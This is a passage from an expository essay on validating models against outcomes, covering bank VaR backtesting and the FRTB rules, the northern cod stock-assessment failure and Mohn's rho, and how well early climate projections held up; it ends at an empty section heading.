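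Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow, and ten or more in the red. Under the 1996 rules, a bank in the green zone held capital of at least three times its ten-day VaR. The yellow zone raised this multiplier by 0.40 to 0.85 unless the bank could show that its model was sound, and the red zone raised it by 1.

The Committee published the probabilities behind these zones. They assume that exceptions on different days are independent.

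| True exception rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the claimed rate therefore lands in the green zone about 44% of the time. A stricter threshold would not solve this, because flagging every model with three or more exceptions would catch 88% of such models but also flag 46% of accurate ones.

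More data would make inaccurate models easier to detect. With 1,000 trading days, the Committee's method would put the top of the green zone at 14 exceptions, and a model with a 2% exception rate would fall in that zone only about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank will have changed its positions and probably its model.

The error in money terms is smaller than a doubled exception rate might suggest. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an exception rate of 2% instead of the intended 1% means the VaR is about 12% too low, and a 3% rate means it is about 19% too low. Fat tails can make the shortfall larger.

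The Committee also had to decide which losses to count. A bank's actual result includes fees, which can hide a trading loss, and the effect of trades made during the day, which the VaR model does not cover. The Committee therefore urged banks to run a second backtest on the result they would have had if they had not changed their positions since the previous evening.

### Testing the rate and the clustering

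Paul Kupiec, an economist at the Federal Reserve, published a formal test of the exception rate in 1995. With x exceptions in n days and a claimed rate p, the statistic is

LR = 2 ln { [(1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ (x/n)ˣ] / [(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ pˣ] }.

The likelihood-ratio statistic compares how probable the data are under the observed exception rate and under the claimed one. If the claimed rate is right, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time in large samples. For 250 days and p = 0.01, it is 3.6 with six exceptions and 5.5 with seven, so the test rejects the model at seven or more. It also rejects a model with no exceptions, which suggests that the VaR forecast is too high. If the true rate is 2%, the test rejects the model only about 24% of the time, much less often than the model reaches the Basel yellow zone, which starts at five exceptions.

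Neither method uses the dates of the exceptions. Four in a year is an ordinary number, but four in one week suggests that the model was slow to respond to a change in the market. Peter Christoffersen's test, from 1998, looks for this by checking whether an exception is more likely on the day after another one. Let n₀₁ be the number of times an exception followed an ordinary day, n₁₁ the number of times one followed another exception, and n₀₀ and n₁₀ the matching counts of ordinary days. Let π₀ and π₁ be the exception rates after ordinary days and after exceptions, and π the overall rate. Then

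LR = 2 ln { [(1 − π₀)ⁿ⁰⁰ π₀ⁿ⁰¹ (1 − π₁)ⁿ¹⁰ π₁ⁿ¹¹] / [(1 − π)ⁿ⁰⁰⁺ⁿ¹⁰ πⁿ⁰¹⁺ⁿ¹¹] },

where the paired digits in the exponents mark the counts, and the threshold is again 3.84.

If a bank has four exceptions in 250 days and they fall on four consecutive days, the statistic is about 23.5, far above the level needed to reject the model, even though the Basel rules put it in the green zone. The statistic is 0.13 if the exceptions are months apart, and also if they fall on alternate days within a fortnight, because the test only compares neighboring days. Later tests use the length of the gaps between exceptions and can detect looser clusters.

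### What the counts showed in practice

Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien (2002) obtained daily data from six large American banks for the late 1990s. The banks' VaRs were mostly too high, so losses rarely exceeded them, but the exceptions tended to occur close together and some were large. A simple time-series model fitted to each bank's past profits and losses, with no information about its positions, forecast the risk about as well as the bank's own model. Most of these banks would have passed the Basel test comfortably, but their models did not track changes in risk well.

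The financial crisis then produced so many exceptions that no subtle statistics were needed to show the models were wrong. UBS disclosed 29 for 2007 and 50 for 2008 in its annual reports, and Deutsche Bank disclosed 12 and 35 for the same years. An accurate model would produce ten or more in only about one year in 4,000. The counts came too late to prevent the losses and gave little indication of how large they were. UBS lost about $18.7 billion on positions linked to American mortgages in 2007, an amount that could not be inferred from its 29 exceptions.

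Exceptions jumped again in March 2020, when markets fell at the start of the pandemic. Under the ordinary rules, this would have raised capital requirements during the crisis. British regulators let banks offset the increase, and an EU law let supervisors disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from deficiencies in the model. In 1996 the Basel Committee had allowed leniency after a major change in markets, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances. There is a good case for not forcing banks to cut back in a panic, but it is a bit generous to say that the models had no deficiency, since they were built on the assumption that recent history represents the future, and that assumption had just failed.

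### Danielsson's argument

Danielsson thinks risk models have a more basic problem than poor calibration. A weather forecaster can treat the weather as given, because the forecast does not change it. A risk model treats market prices the same way, but when many banks act on similar models, their trades move the prices. Danielsson concludes, as a corollary to Goodhart's law, that a risk model breaks down when people use it for its intended purpose. He compares risk models to the economic models that failed in the 1970s, which were the target of the Lucas critique.

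His main example is the Russian debt crisis of 1998. The volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40, which pushed many banks over their risk limits. A bank exactly at its VaR limit, whose VaR rose in proportion, would have had to sell 60% of its position to return to the limit. Using a model fitted to calm markets to set limits therefore helped make markets more volatile, because many banks sold the same assets, prices fell further and buyers became scarce.

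Danielsson acknowledges that the evidence for blaming regulation itself is weaker. In the 1987 stock market crash, investors with similar hedging strategies all tried to sell at once without any regulator telling them to. The banks of 1998 also used their own models, which were not identical. He concludes that nobody yet knew whether the rules made crises worse, and puts the burden of proof on the regulators. He also accepts that risk models are reliable in stable periods, so the corollary does not always hold. *Blame the Models* (Danielsson, 2008) similarly recommends the models for frequent small losses but not for events that threaten the whole financial system.

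His other argument applies even without a crisis. Because VaR depends on a single point of the distribution, a bank can use options to reduce losses around that point in exchange for larger losses beyond it. Suppose a trading desk loses $10 million on 2% of days and breaks even on the rest, so its 99% VaR is $10 million. It then rearranges its positions so that it loses $50 million on 0.8% of days instead.

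| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per day | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 99% VaR | $10 million | 0 |
| Average loss on the worst 2.5% of days | $8 million | $16 million |

The average loss has doubled and the VaR has vanished. The backtest would not reveal this, because the desk now has two exceptions a year on average, fewer than the 2.5 that the rules expect, and would land in the green zone about 95% of the time. No assumption in the model is false here. The VaR is correct, and it is simply a bad proxy for the danger to the bank. (A real bank does not know its tail this precisely, as Danielsson concedes, but it only needs to know roughly where the 1% point lies.)

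A bank can also lower its VaR by changing the model. In January 2012, a London trading unit of JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model that cut its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The unit lost about $6.2 billion that year, and in its own inquiry the bank found errors in the spreadsheets behind the new model. The optimizer's curse applies here too, because traders who look for the best return per dollar of VaR will tend to find positions whose risk the model understates, even if they don't intend to.

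### Expected shortfall and stress tests

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee rewrote its trading-risk rules in the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), replacing VaR with expected shortfall for calculating capital. Expected shortfall at 97.5% is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, shown in the last row of the table above. Unlike VaR, it captures losses moved further into the tail. If losses follow a bell curve, it is almost the same as the 99% VaR, at 2.34 standard deviations against 2.33. If they follow a common fat-tailed alternative, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, it is 11% higher than the 99% VaR.

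But expected shortfall is harder to check, because it depends on the size of the losses on about six days a year, and the largest of these can dominate the average. Statisticians have devised backtests for it, but banks still backtest VaR under the Basel Committee's current rules, *Internal models approach*. A model can therefore pass the backtest because it correctly predicts how often losses exceed a threshold, yet be badly wrong about the size of those losses, which now determines the capital banks must hold.

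The new rules also require a backtest of each trading desk, with a limit of 12 exceptions at the 99% level and 30 at the 97.5% level. These limits are loose. A desk with a true exception rate of 5%, five times the claimed rate, would stay within the limit of 12 about half the time, according to the Committee's 1996 probabilities. If outcomes were normally distributed, that desk's VaR would be 29% too low.

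In a stress test, the bank or its regulator instead specifies a scenario, such as a repeat of 2008, and calculates what the current positions would lose. They don't have to estimate how likely the scenario is, and it can include correlations that jump and assets that nobody will buy. But the test covers only the scenarios that someone thought of, and most of those never happen, so there is usually no actual loss to compare with the prediction.

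A stress test can become a target too. The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to pass one with public equations, which their regulator did not update as the housing market changed. Both were still passing shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015) found that the outdated equations greatly underestimated mortgage defaults. The Federal Reserve (2026) has finalized changes to its annual test of large American banks, intended to make the test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. Publishing a test lets outsiders find its mistakes, but it also makes it easier for banks to build portfolios that exploit them.

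### Comparing the risk model with the pricing model

A bank's traders and accountants usually value its positions with detailed pricing models. Its risk model has to value the same positions under hundreds of scenarios, so it uses shortcuts, such as leaving out some of the factors that affect prices. The FRTB's profit-and-loss attribution test measures how much these shortcuts matter.

Each day, the bank calculates two results for every desk, both for the previous evening's positions. The hypothetical result uses the full pricing models and the day's market data. The risk-theoretical result uses the risk model's own valuation method and only the factors it includes. After 250 days the bank compares the two series in two ways:

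- Spearman correlation: the bank ranks the days from worst to best in each series and correlates the ranks. This must be above 0.80 for the green zone, and below 0.70 the desk is in the red zone.
- Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance: for any amount of money, the bank compares the share of days with results at or below it in each series, and takes the largest gap. This must be below 0.09 for green, and above 0.12 is red.

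A desk in the red zone on either measure must use the standardized approach, which applies risk weights set by regulators and normally requires more capital. A desk in the amber zone in between faces a smaller penalty.

This test is useful because every day provides information. A backtest at the 99% level gets most of its information from two or three days a year, whereas a missing factor can disturb the match between the two series on an ordinary day. The test can therefore expose a faulty shortcut before the shortcut has cost the bank money.

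However, a desk can pass this test despite some errors in its risk model. If the model reproduces 80% of every gain and loss, the rank correlation is still 1. With bell-shaped results, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is about 0.05 in a long sample, and even with the extra noise in a 250-day sample the desk would usually be in the green zone. If the bank derives its VaR from the same results, the VaR is 20% too low and the desk has about eight exceptions a year. The limit is 12, so the desk would normally pass both tests.

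Desks that hedge well can also do badly on the test. Suppose that factors missing from the risk model add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to a desk's daily result, and that the modeled part has a standard deviation of 1. The rank correlation is 0.98. If the desk hedges away most of the modeled part, reducing its standard deviation to 0.2, the desk becomes much safer. But with the same model, the correlation falls to 0.69, which puts the desk in the red zone.

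The pricing model and the risk model can agree and both be wrong. If the pricing model misvalues a mortgage security, a risk model that has the same error will pass the attribution test. The test also uses market moves that have already happened, so it cannot detect a wrong assumption about which moves are likely tomorrow. Detecting that error still requires a backtest, which has low statistical power.

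### The rules in 2026

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have kept the attribution test but want to suspend its consequences. The American agencies proposed their version of the FRTB on March 19, 2026. Under the proposal, a desk that failed its backtest would immediately lose the use of its internal model, but failing the attribution test would have no automatic effect for the first three years, according to the law firm memo *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (Simpson Thacher, 2026).

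The European Union took a similar line in June. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), banks would use the test only for monitoring from 2027 to 2029. The Commission argued that several desks had struggled to pass even where their models might not be at fault, and that European banks should not face stricter rules than their competitors. The hedging example gives some support to the first argument, while the second is unrelated to whether the test works. The measures still faced a period of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. Britain planned to apply the standardized approach from 2027 and the rules for internal models from 2028.

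Many banks may avoid the tests by giving up their internal models. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reported that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which were already subject to the new rules, chose the standardized approach. June's relief changed few minds in Europe, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026). By early December the Commission was working on permanent reforms, but risk managers interviewed for *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) expected only a small increase in the use of internal models, limited to a few desks. The standardized formula is also a simplified model of a bank's risk, but a bank that uses it for all its desks does not have to pass either test.

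## The northern cod collapse: when the observations are biased too

Nobody can count the fish in the sea, so fisheries scientists estimate the size of a stock with a model. They check the model against observations that are themselves proxies for abundance, whereas a bank can backtest its forecast against a loss that is known the same day and that hardly anyone disputes. In the 1980s, one of these proxies made the cod off Newfoundland look more plentiful than they were. The Canadian government closed the fishery there, once the largest cod fishery in the world, in 1992.

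### How a stock assessment works

An assessment starts from the catch, broken down by the age of the fish. *Introduction to Sequential Population Analysis* describes the usual family of methods for estimating the number of living fish from this data. The methods follow each cohort (the fish spawned in one year) as it passes through the fishery.

Suppose boats have taken 30, 20, 15 and 10 million fish from a cohort over four years. Leaving aside deaths from other causes, at least 75 million fish were alive at the start. If 5 million are still alive, the starting number was 80 million, and if 10 million are alive, it was 85 million, so a bad guess about the survivors changes the estimate little. But if a cohort has been fished for only one year, a catch of 30 million could have come from 40 million fish or from 400 million. Scientists can therefore use catches to estimate past stocks much more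 accurately than the present stock, which they need to know to set the quota.

To estimate the present stock, scientists use an abundance index, a measurement that they assume is proportional to the number of fish. Some indices come from research surveys, in which a government ship tows a standard net at randomly chosen places. Another is the commercial catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes per hour of trawling. For this index, the assumption is C/E = qN, where C is the catch, E the effort, N the size of the stock and q a constant. Scientists fit the model by finding the stock sizes that best reproduce both the catches and the indices.

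They also need a natural mortality rate, which covers deaths from everything except fishing. For cod they traditionally assumed 0.2 a year, which means about 18% of the fish die annually from these causes. The quota is then a share of the estimated stock. Canada's target at the time was to catch fewer than one in five of the cod large enough to fish.

### Why catch rates stay high

Catch per unit of effort would be proportional to abundance if boats fished at random, but skippers go where the fish are, and a shrinking stock often withdraws into its best habitat and stays dense there.

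The table follows a hypothetical stock that shrinks in this way in a sea divided into 100 equal squares. The boats fish only in occupied squares, while the survey samples all 100.

| True stock | Occupied squares | Fish per occupied square | Commercial catch rate | Average survey catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 720 | 80 | 9 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 400 | 50 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 140 | 20 | 7 | 7 | 1.4 |

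The stock has fallen by 86%, from 1,000 to 140, but the commercial catch rate has fallen by only 30%. Better nets and sonar could easily offset even that smaller decline. An analyst who assumes that the catch rate is proportional to the stock would estimate the final stock at 700. A quota of 20% of that estimate would be 140, the entire remaining stock.

The survey average is the better index because it is right in every row, but it becomes more erratic as the fish bunch together, which is when it matters most. With 25 tows at independently chosen places, its standard error is 10% of the average when cod occupy 80 squares and 40% when they occupy 20.

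### From the 200-mile limit to the moratorium

The annual catch of northern cod, much of it taken by foreign trawlers, peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The stock then declined through the 1970s. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and its scientists expected a quick recovery. The government raised the quota from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984. Walters and Maguire point out in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (1996) that overly optimistic long-term forecasts encouraged companies to build too much fishing capacity, and overestimates of the current stock led to excessive quotas.

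Canadian trawlers fished offshore in winter, when cod gather in dense schools, and the trawlers' catch rates rose. The research surveys also showed growth in the stock, but less of it. Assessment scientists used both the catch rates and the surveys, and tended to settle on estimates in between. The surveys were noisy, and an unusually high result in 1986 made the optimistic reading easier to believe.

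The inshore fishers disagreed. They used traps and other fixed gear to catch cod that came to the coast in summer, and their catches fell for several years after 1982. Their association commissioned a review by biologists at Memorial University in Newfoundland, who argued in 1986 that the official estimates were too high. Government scientists had a reasonable alternative explanation, that cold coastal water was keeping the cod offshore. Inshore catches had always varied a lot, and nobody had a good method for turning them into an index. But catches from gear that stays in one place are a useful check on catches from boats that follow the fish. In the example above, a trap in a square that the cod abandon early would catch nothing while the trawlers still did well.

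A new assessment in early 1989 sharply reduced the estimated stock. Under the usual target, the quota for that year should have been about 125,000 tonnes, less than half the 1988 quota of 266,000. The government feared the effect on jobs and set the quota at 235,000. In 1990 an independent Northern Cod Review Panel called for less fishing, but the cuts that followed were small. In February 1992 the government lowered the quota to 120,000 tonnes, and in July it declared a moratorium that put about 30,000 people out of work.

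Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, examined the role of the catch-rate assumption by re-estimating the past stock from research surveys alone and by trying other relationships between catch rate and abundance. Shelton found that the commercial data had inflated the estimates in some years but, contrary to the popular account, saw no evidence that the assumed relationship was a significant factor in the collapse. The 1989 decision supports this conclusion, since by then the scientists had corrected much of the error and the government still allowed nearly twice the catch they advised.

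### Overfishing, cold water and natural mortality

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's current model estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over peaked at about 2.5 in 1992–94. At that rate, 92% of the fish would die within a year even without fishing. The department links the collapse of the wider ecosystem to extreme cold as well as overfishing. Capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. The cod spawning stock also kept shrinking until 1995, three years into the moratorium, which is hard to explain by fishing alone.

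Biologists who blamed fishing had already tested an earlier version of this explanation. In *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, Myers and Cadigan (1994) traced the apparent rise in natural deaths to an assumption that survey errors for different ages of fish are independent. If a survey ship hits several dense schools, its counts will be too high for many ages at once. An analyst who treats these counts as separate measurements will be too confident that the fish existed. When the fish fail to appear the next year and catches do not account for them, a rise in natural deaths seems to be the only explanation left. Once Myers and Cadigan allowed for shared errors, they found no support for such a rise.

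A shortage of young fish was another possible explanation for the collapse. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, examined six collapsed Canadian cod populations and could not detect any fall in the number of young fish joining them. They calculated that their test would almost certainly have detected an overall reduction of 20%. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) concluded that increased fishing had caused the declines and, often, the collapses.

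Natural mortality is hard to estimate because these models calculate it largely as a remainder. It can include any death that the recorded catches do not explain, such as those of small cod that crews threw overboard dead and never reported. The current model allows for unreported catches, but if it allows for too few, it counts some deaths from fishing as natural. It seems likely that overfishing had badly reduced the stock by 1990 and that something else contributed to the collapse. How much each contributed is still unresolved, as is often the case when several assumptions could have failed together.

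### Retrospective analysis and Mohn's rho

Successive assessments in the 1980s tended to lower the estimates for earlier years. Much of the error was discovered this way. As a cohort passed through the fishery, the accumulated catches showed that it had never contained as many fish as the indices implied.

Analysts use retrospective analysis to look for such revisions deliberately. They fit the model to all the data, then refit it without the latest year, then without the latest two years, and so on. Each shortened fit gives an estimate for its own final year, and that estimate would have determined the quota. The analysts compare it with the full fit's estimate for the same year. If the model is sound, the differences should go in both directions; a consistent tendency in one direction is called a retrospective pattern.

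The usual summary is Mohn's rho, which the Canadian fisheries scientist Robert Mohn introduced in 1999. It is the average relative difference over n shortened fits:

ρ = (1/n) Σ (B_short − B_full) / B_full,

where B_short is the estimate for the final year of a shortened fit and B_full is the full fit's estimate for that year. Here is an invented stock, in thousands of tonnes, with a full fit that uses data up to 2025.

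| Final year of shortened fit | B_short | B_full | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 250 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 2021 | 234 | 180 | 0.30 |
| 2022 | 192 | 160 | 0.20 |
| 2023 | 165 | 150 | 0.10 |
| 2024 | 147 | 140 | 0.05 |

The differences add up to 0.90, so rho is 0.18, meaning the shortened fits' estimates were on average 18% higher than the full fit's. The last two differences are small partly because the full fit has only one or two more years of data than those two shortened fits.

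Simulations by Whitten, Muradian and colleagues (2014), in *Looking in the rear-view mirror*, led to a common rule of thumb that a rho above 0.20 is a cause for concern in long-lived species. The invented stock's rho is just below that threshold, though all five estimates were higher than those from the full fit. Five errors in the same direction are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem, because consecutive fits share most of their data and therefore most of their errors. Rajakaruna (2003) fed realistic random errors into one standard assessment method and found that retrospective patterns often arose by chance.

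Rho also doesn't show what caused a pattern. A rise in natural mortality, a growing share of unreported catch and a change in how easily the survey net catches fish can all produce similar revisions. In each case, something the model holds constant has changed, as in the structural breaks in money-demand equations.

Rho also does not measure how far estimates are from the true stock size, because it compares them only with later estimates. If boats had always reported two-thirds of their catch, a model built on those reports would underestimate the stock by about a third in every fit. The fits would agree with one another, so rho would be zero.

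Some assessment scientists in the northeastern United States nevertheless use rho as a correction. They divide the latest estimate by 1 + rho, so an estimate of 130 for the invented stock would become 110. This is often prudent when rho is positive, because it lowers the quota. But in simulations where the true stock is known, the correction sometimes makes the estimate less accurate.

### Biomass estimates across 230 stocks

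In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world’s fisheries* (2024), Edgar, Bates and colleagues applied the same idea to published assessments. They collected 986 assessments of 230 stocks and made 756 comparisons between an estimate published at the time and the latest assessment's estimate for the same year. They compared estimates of depletion, which is the spawning biomass (the total weight of mature females) as a share of its historical maximum.

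On average, the older assessments overstated this share by 11.5%. Their estimates were biased upward for two-thirds of the stocks. About 17% of the older estimates were more than one and a half times the later figure, and 8.5% were more than double it. These revisions were much larger than the uncertainty ranges published with individual assessments, which usually leave out uncertainty about the choice of model.

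The errors were largest for the most depleted stocks. For a collapsed stock, meaning one below 10% of its maximum, an estimate made 14 years before the latest assessment was typically about twice the later figure. For a stock at its maximum, the estimate was about 19% too low. Many overfished stocks also appeared to be growing at the end of one assessment, but the growth disappeared in the next. Edgar and colleagues call these phantom recoveries. After adjusting for the bias, they estimated that 24 of the 230 stocks had collapsed, compared with 13 in the latest assessments.

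All of this takes the latest assessment as the standard because it uses the most data and knowledge. That is a sensible guess, but next year's assessment may show that the present one is biased too.

A selection effect related to the optimizer's curse also contributes to these differences. Stocks count as collapsed if their latest estimate is very low, and some of those estimates will be too low because of error. Older estimates for those stocks will then look too high even if they were unbiased. A rough calculation can assume that true depletion is spread around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.7 on a logarithmic scale, and that old and new estimates have independent, unbiased errors of 0.3 on the same scale. The older estimates would then typically be 24% higher for stocks with a latest estimate of 0.1, and 13% lower for stocks with a latest estimate of 1. On these assumptions, selection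 would account for much of the apparent underestimation of healthy stocks, but only a small part of the doubling among collapsed ones. It would not affect the overall average of 11.5%, which includes every stock.

Edgar and colleagues also classified the stocks by their condition five years earlier, and the results changed little. This only partly resolves the objection, because errors in an assessment tend to persist from one year to the next.

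Other fisheries scientists were divided. In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, Froese and Pauly (2024) accepted the findings and argued that current models overestimate how productive stocks are and how fast they recover. Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington replied, in remarks that Saving Seafood (2024) republished, that many of the recommended precautions were already in place. Hilborn is right that many managers look at past revisions, but Edgar and colleagues found no sign that recent assessments were less biased than older ones.

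### Northern cod's new status

Canada sorts its fish stocks into three zones by spawning biomass. A stock is in the Critical Zone if its biomass is below a limit, in the Cautious Zone if it is between that limit and a higher threshold, and in the Healthy Zone if it is above the threshold. For northern cod, the limit used to be the average spawning biomass of the 1980s, and in the last assessments that used this limit, the stock was at about half of it.

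In 2023 scientists approved a revised assessment model that extends back to 1954 and a new limit set at 40% of the biomass that would support the largest sustainable catch. These changes moved the stock out of the Critical Zone, and the government lifted the moratorium in 2024. The stock had grown little since 2016, so its change in status came mainly from the new method. The revision was defensible, because one decade's average is an arbitrary standard and the longer record gives a better idea of what the stock can sustain.

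Real growth followed, by the department's estimates. The Healthy Zone starts at twice the limit.

| Start of year | Spawning biomass (thousand tonnes) | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 338 | 1.42 |
| 2025 | 449 | 1.89 |
| 2026 | 542 | 2.28 |

The 95% interval for the 2026 multiple is 1.4 to 3.7, and the department estimates a 70% chance that the stock is in the Healthy Zone.

The limit itself has also moved, because it depends on natural mortality, growth and other quantities that the department re-estimates. Changes in some of these have lowered it, and the department acknowledges that the stock's status has therefore tended to improve more than its biomass. One of the inputs is weight at age, and northern cod have been getting lighter for their age since 2015. Poor growth can therefore lower the limit, which makes it an awkward benchmark for the stock's health.

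Retrospective revisions had also returned. Fishers were sending back fewer tags from marked cod than the larger catches should have produced, which implied lighter fishing than the surveys and catch reports did. The scientists left out the tag data from 2020 onward, and the revisions went away. Leaving out the data probably lowered the estimated stock, because lighter fishing for a given catch implies more fish. But nobody knows why fewer tags came back, and the department calls the exclusion an interim measure. Something may also have changed in the surveys. For example, more cod may now spend the winter in bays that the ship does not visit. The ship's survey has no usable data for 2021 or 2022 and was incomplete in 2025.

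On June 12, 2026, the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, said it remained concerned about the stock's long-term sustainability. In *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026), Oceana Canada accused the department of overstating the recovery by shifting its benchmarks, and put total removals, including recreational and foreign catches, at more than 65,000 tonnes.

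That is about 12% of the estimated spawning biomass, a much smaller share than in the 1980s. At nearly the same level of removals, the department projects a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 and a 5% chance that it will be back in the Critical Zone. If nobody fishes, the chance of a smaller stock is 21%. These projections assume that capelin stay at their average level for 2024–26, when they were close to their most abundant since the collapse.

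## Climate projections: a simplified model that mostly held

The simplest climate models treat the whole Earth as one object with a single temperature. This is a far greater simplification than a stock assessment makes when it follows each age group of a fish population separately, yet most of the early forecasts of global warming came close to the warming that followed.

These models rest on one equation for the planet's energy budget:

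N = F − λΔT.

F is the forcing, measured in watts per square meter. It is the change in the energy budget caused by something outside the climate system, such as added carbon dioxide. ΔT is the warming, and λ is the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. The remainder, N = F − λΔT, mostly heats the oceans. Once the oceans stop warming, N is zero and ΔT = F/λ. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air gives a forcing of about 3.7, so if λ is 1.23, the planet eventually warms by 3.0°C. Climate scientists call the final warming from a doubling the equilibrium climate sensitivity. Clouds, water vapor and melting ice enter the equation only through their effect on λ, which the model holds constant.

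### A projection from 1975

The geochemist Wallace Broecker made such a forecast in *Climatic change* (1975), when the world had been cooling slightly for three decades. He expected carbon dioxide to reverse the trend within about ten years. *Happy 35th birthday, global warming!* (Stefan, 2010), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, retraces the calculation.

Broecker assumed that fossil-fuel emissions would grow by 3% a year and that half of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air. Under these assumptions, the concentration rose from 295 parts per million in 1900 to 403 in 2010, compared with an actual 2010 figure of 390. In the model, each 10% increase in concentration adds 0.3°C, or 2.2°C for a doubling. The rise from 295 to 403 equals about 3.27 such increases, which gives about 1.0°C of warming. For the 20th century alone, Broecker projected 0.8°C, and the measured warming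 was about 0.7°C.

Some of this accuracy was luck. Broecker ignored the time the oceans take to warm, and allowing for it would have cut the result by about a third. But he also used a lower sensitivity than the 3°C or so that later research favored. With a sensitivity of 3°C and a third taken off for the oceans, the same carbon dioxide gives 0.9°C. Broecker also left out the other greenhouse gases and made the forecast conditional on man-made dust being unimportant. Such particles, now usually called aerosols, reflect sunlight, and their cooling happened to offset most of the warming from the omitted gases.

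### Separating the inputs from the physics

A climate projection can fail because of an input error, such as a wrong guess about future emissions, or because of a structural error in the physics. Economists can separate the two by putting the true inputs into the old equations, as Hacche did with money demand. Rerunning a climate model from the 1970s is harder. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared warming per unit of forcing instead:

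1. For each projection, they took the temperatures and the man-made forcing from its publication date up to 2017, or to its end if that came sooner.
2. They fitted a line to temperature against forcing. Its slope is the warming per watt per square meter.
3. They multiplied the slope by 3.7 to express it as the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide while the oceans are still catching up. They call this the implied transient climate response, or TCR.
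4. They did the same for the real world, combining five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of the actual forcing.
5. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

Suppose a model forecasts 1°C of warming from a forcing of 2, but the forcing turns out to be 1.5 and the planet warms by 0.75°C. The forecast was a third too high, but warming per unit of forcing is 0.5°C in both cases, so the observed warming is consistent with the model's physics.

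Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They left one from 2007 out of the main count because ten years of data were too few. Ten of the 17 were consistent with observations on temperature alone, while four were too warm and three too cool. The number consistent with observations rose to 14 when the comparison used warming per unit of forcing.

The adjustment could also turn a pass into a failure. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell was among the most accurate on temperature, but it failed on implied TCR because its physics was too sensitive and its forcing too low. A 1971 model with an unusually low sensitivity failed both tests. The rise from 10 to 14 still slightly overstates the improvement. The average score was 0.69 by either method, on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The second comparison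 also has to allow for uncertainty about the actual forcing, which widens the margins of error and makes the test easier to pass.

### Hansen's 1988 scenarios

The best-known projection in the set is by James Hansen of NASA, who presented it to the US Senate in 1988. It had three scenarios. In A, emissions grew fast. In B, which Hansen thought the most plausible, they grew more slowly. In C, greenhouse gases stopped rising in 2000. The table gives the warming trends in °C per decade, as reported by RealClimate (2018) and in the January 2026 update of its *Model-Observation Comparisons*. The observed trend is from NASA's temperature record.

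| | 1984–2017 | 1984–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Scenario B | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Scenario C | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Observed | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Between 1988 and 2017, Scenario B overestimated warming by about 54%, partly because its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing. Hansen's team had set up the scenarios in 1983, before governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out ozone-damaging CFCs, and Scenario B overestimated CFCs and methane in particular. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much per unit of forcing. Part of this excess arises because model output uses air temperature everywhere, while the records use water temperature at sea, which makes the models look about 7% too warm. The rest is well within the uncertainty, but it probably reflects a real fault in the model. Its equilibrium sensitivity was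 4.2°C, and RealClimate estimates that 3.6°C would have fitted better.

Critics asked why, if the physics were right, the scenario with the wrong greenhouse gases fit best. *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018), a post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, pointed out that the observed trend matched Scenario C, although real greenhouse gases had kept rising after 2000. The question was fair, and correcting the inputs does not fully answer it, because Scenario C also fails the implied-TCR test. However, that test is unreliable for Scenario C, because the scenario's simulated oceans keep warming after the forcing levels off, which inflates the ratio. Eight more years of observations have helped to settle the matter, since the observed trend was much closer to C than to B in 2017 but somewhat closer to B by 2025.

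### Models with very high sensitivity

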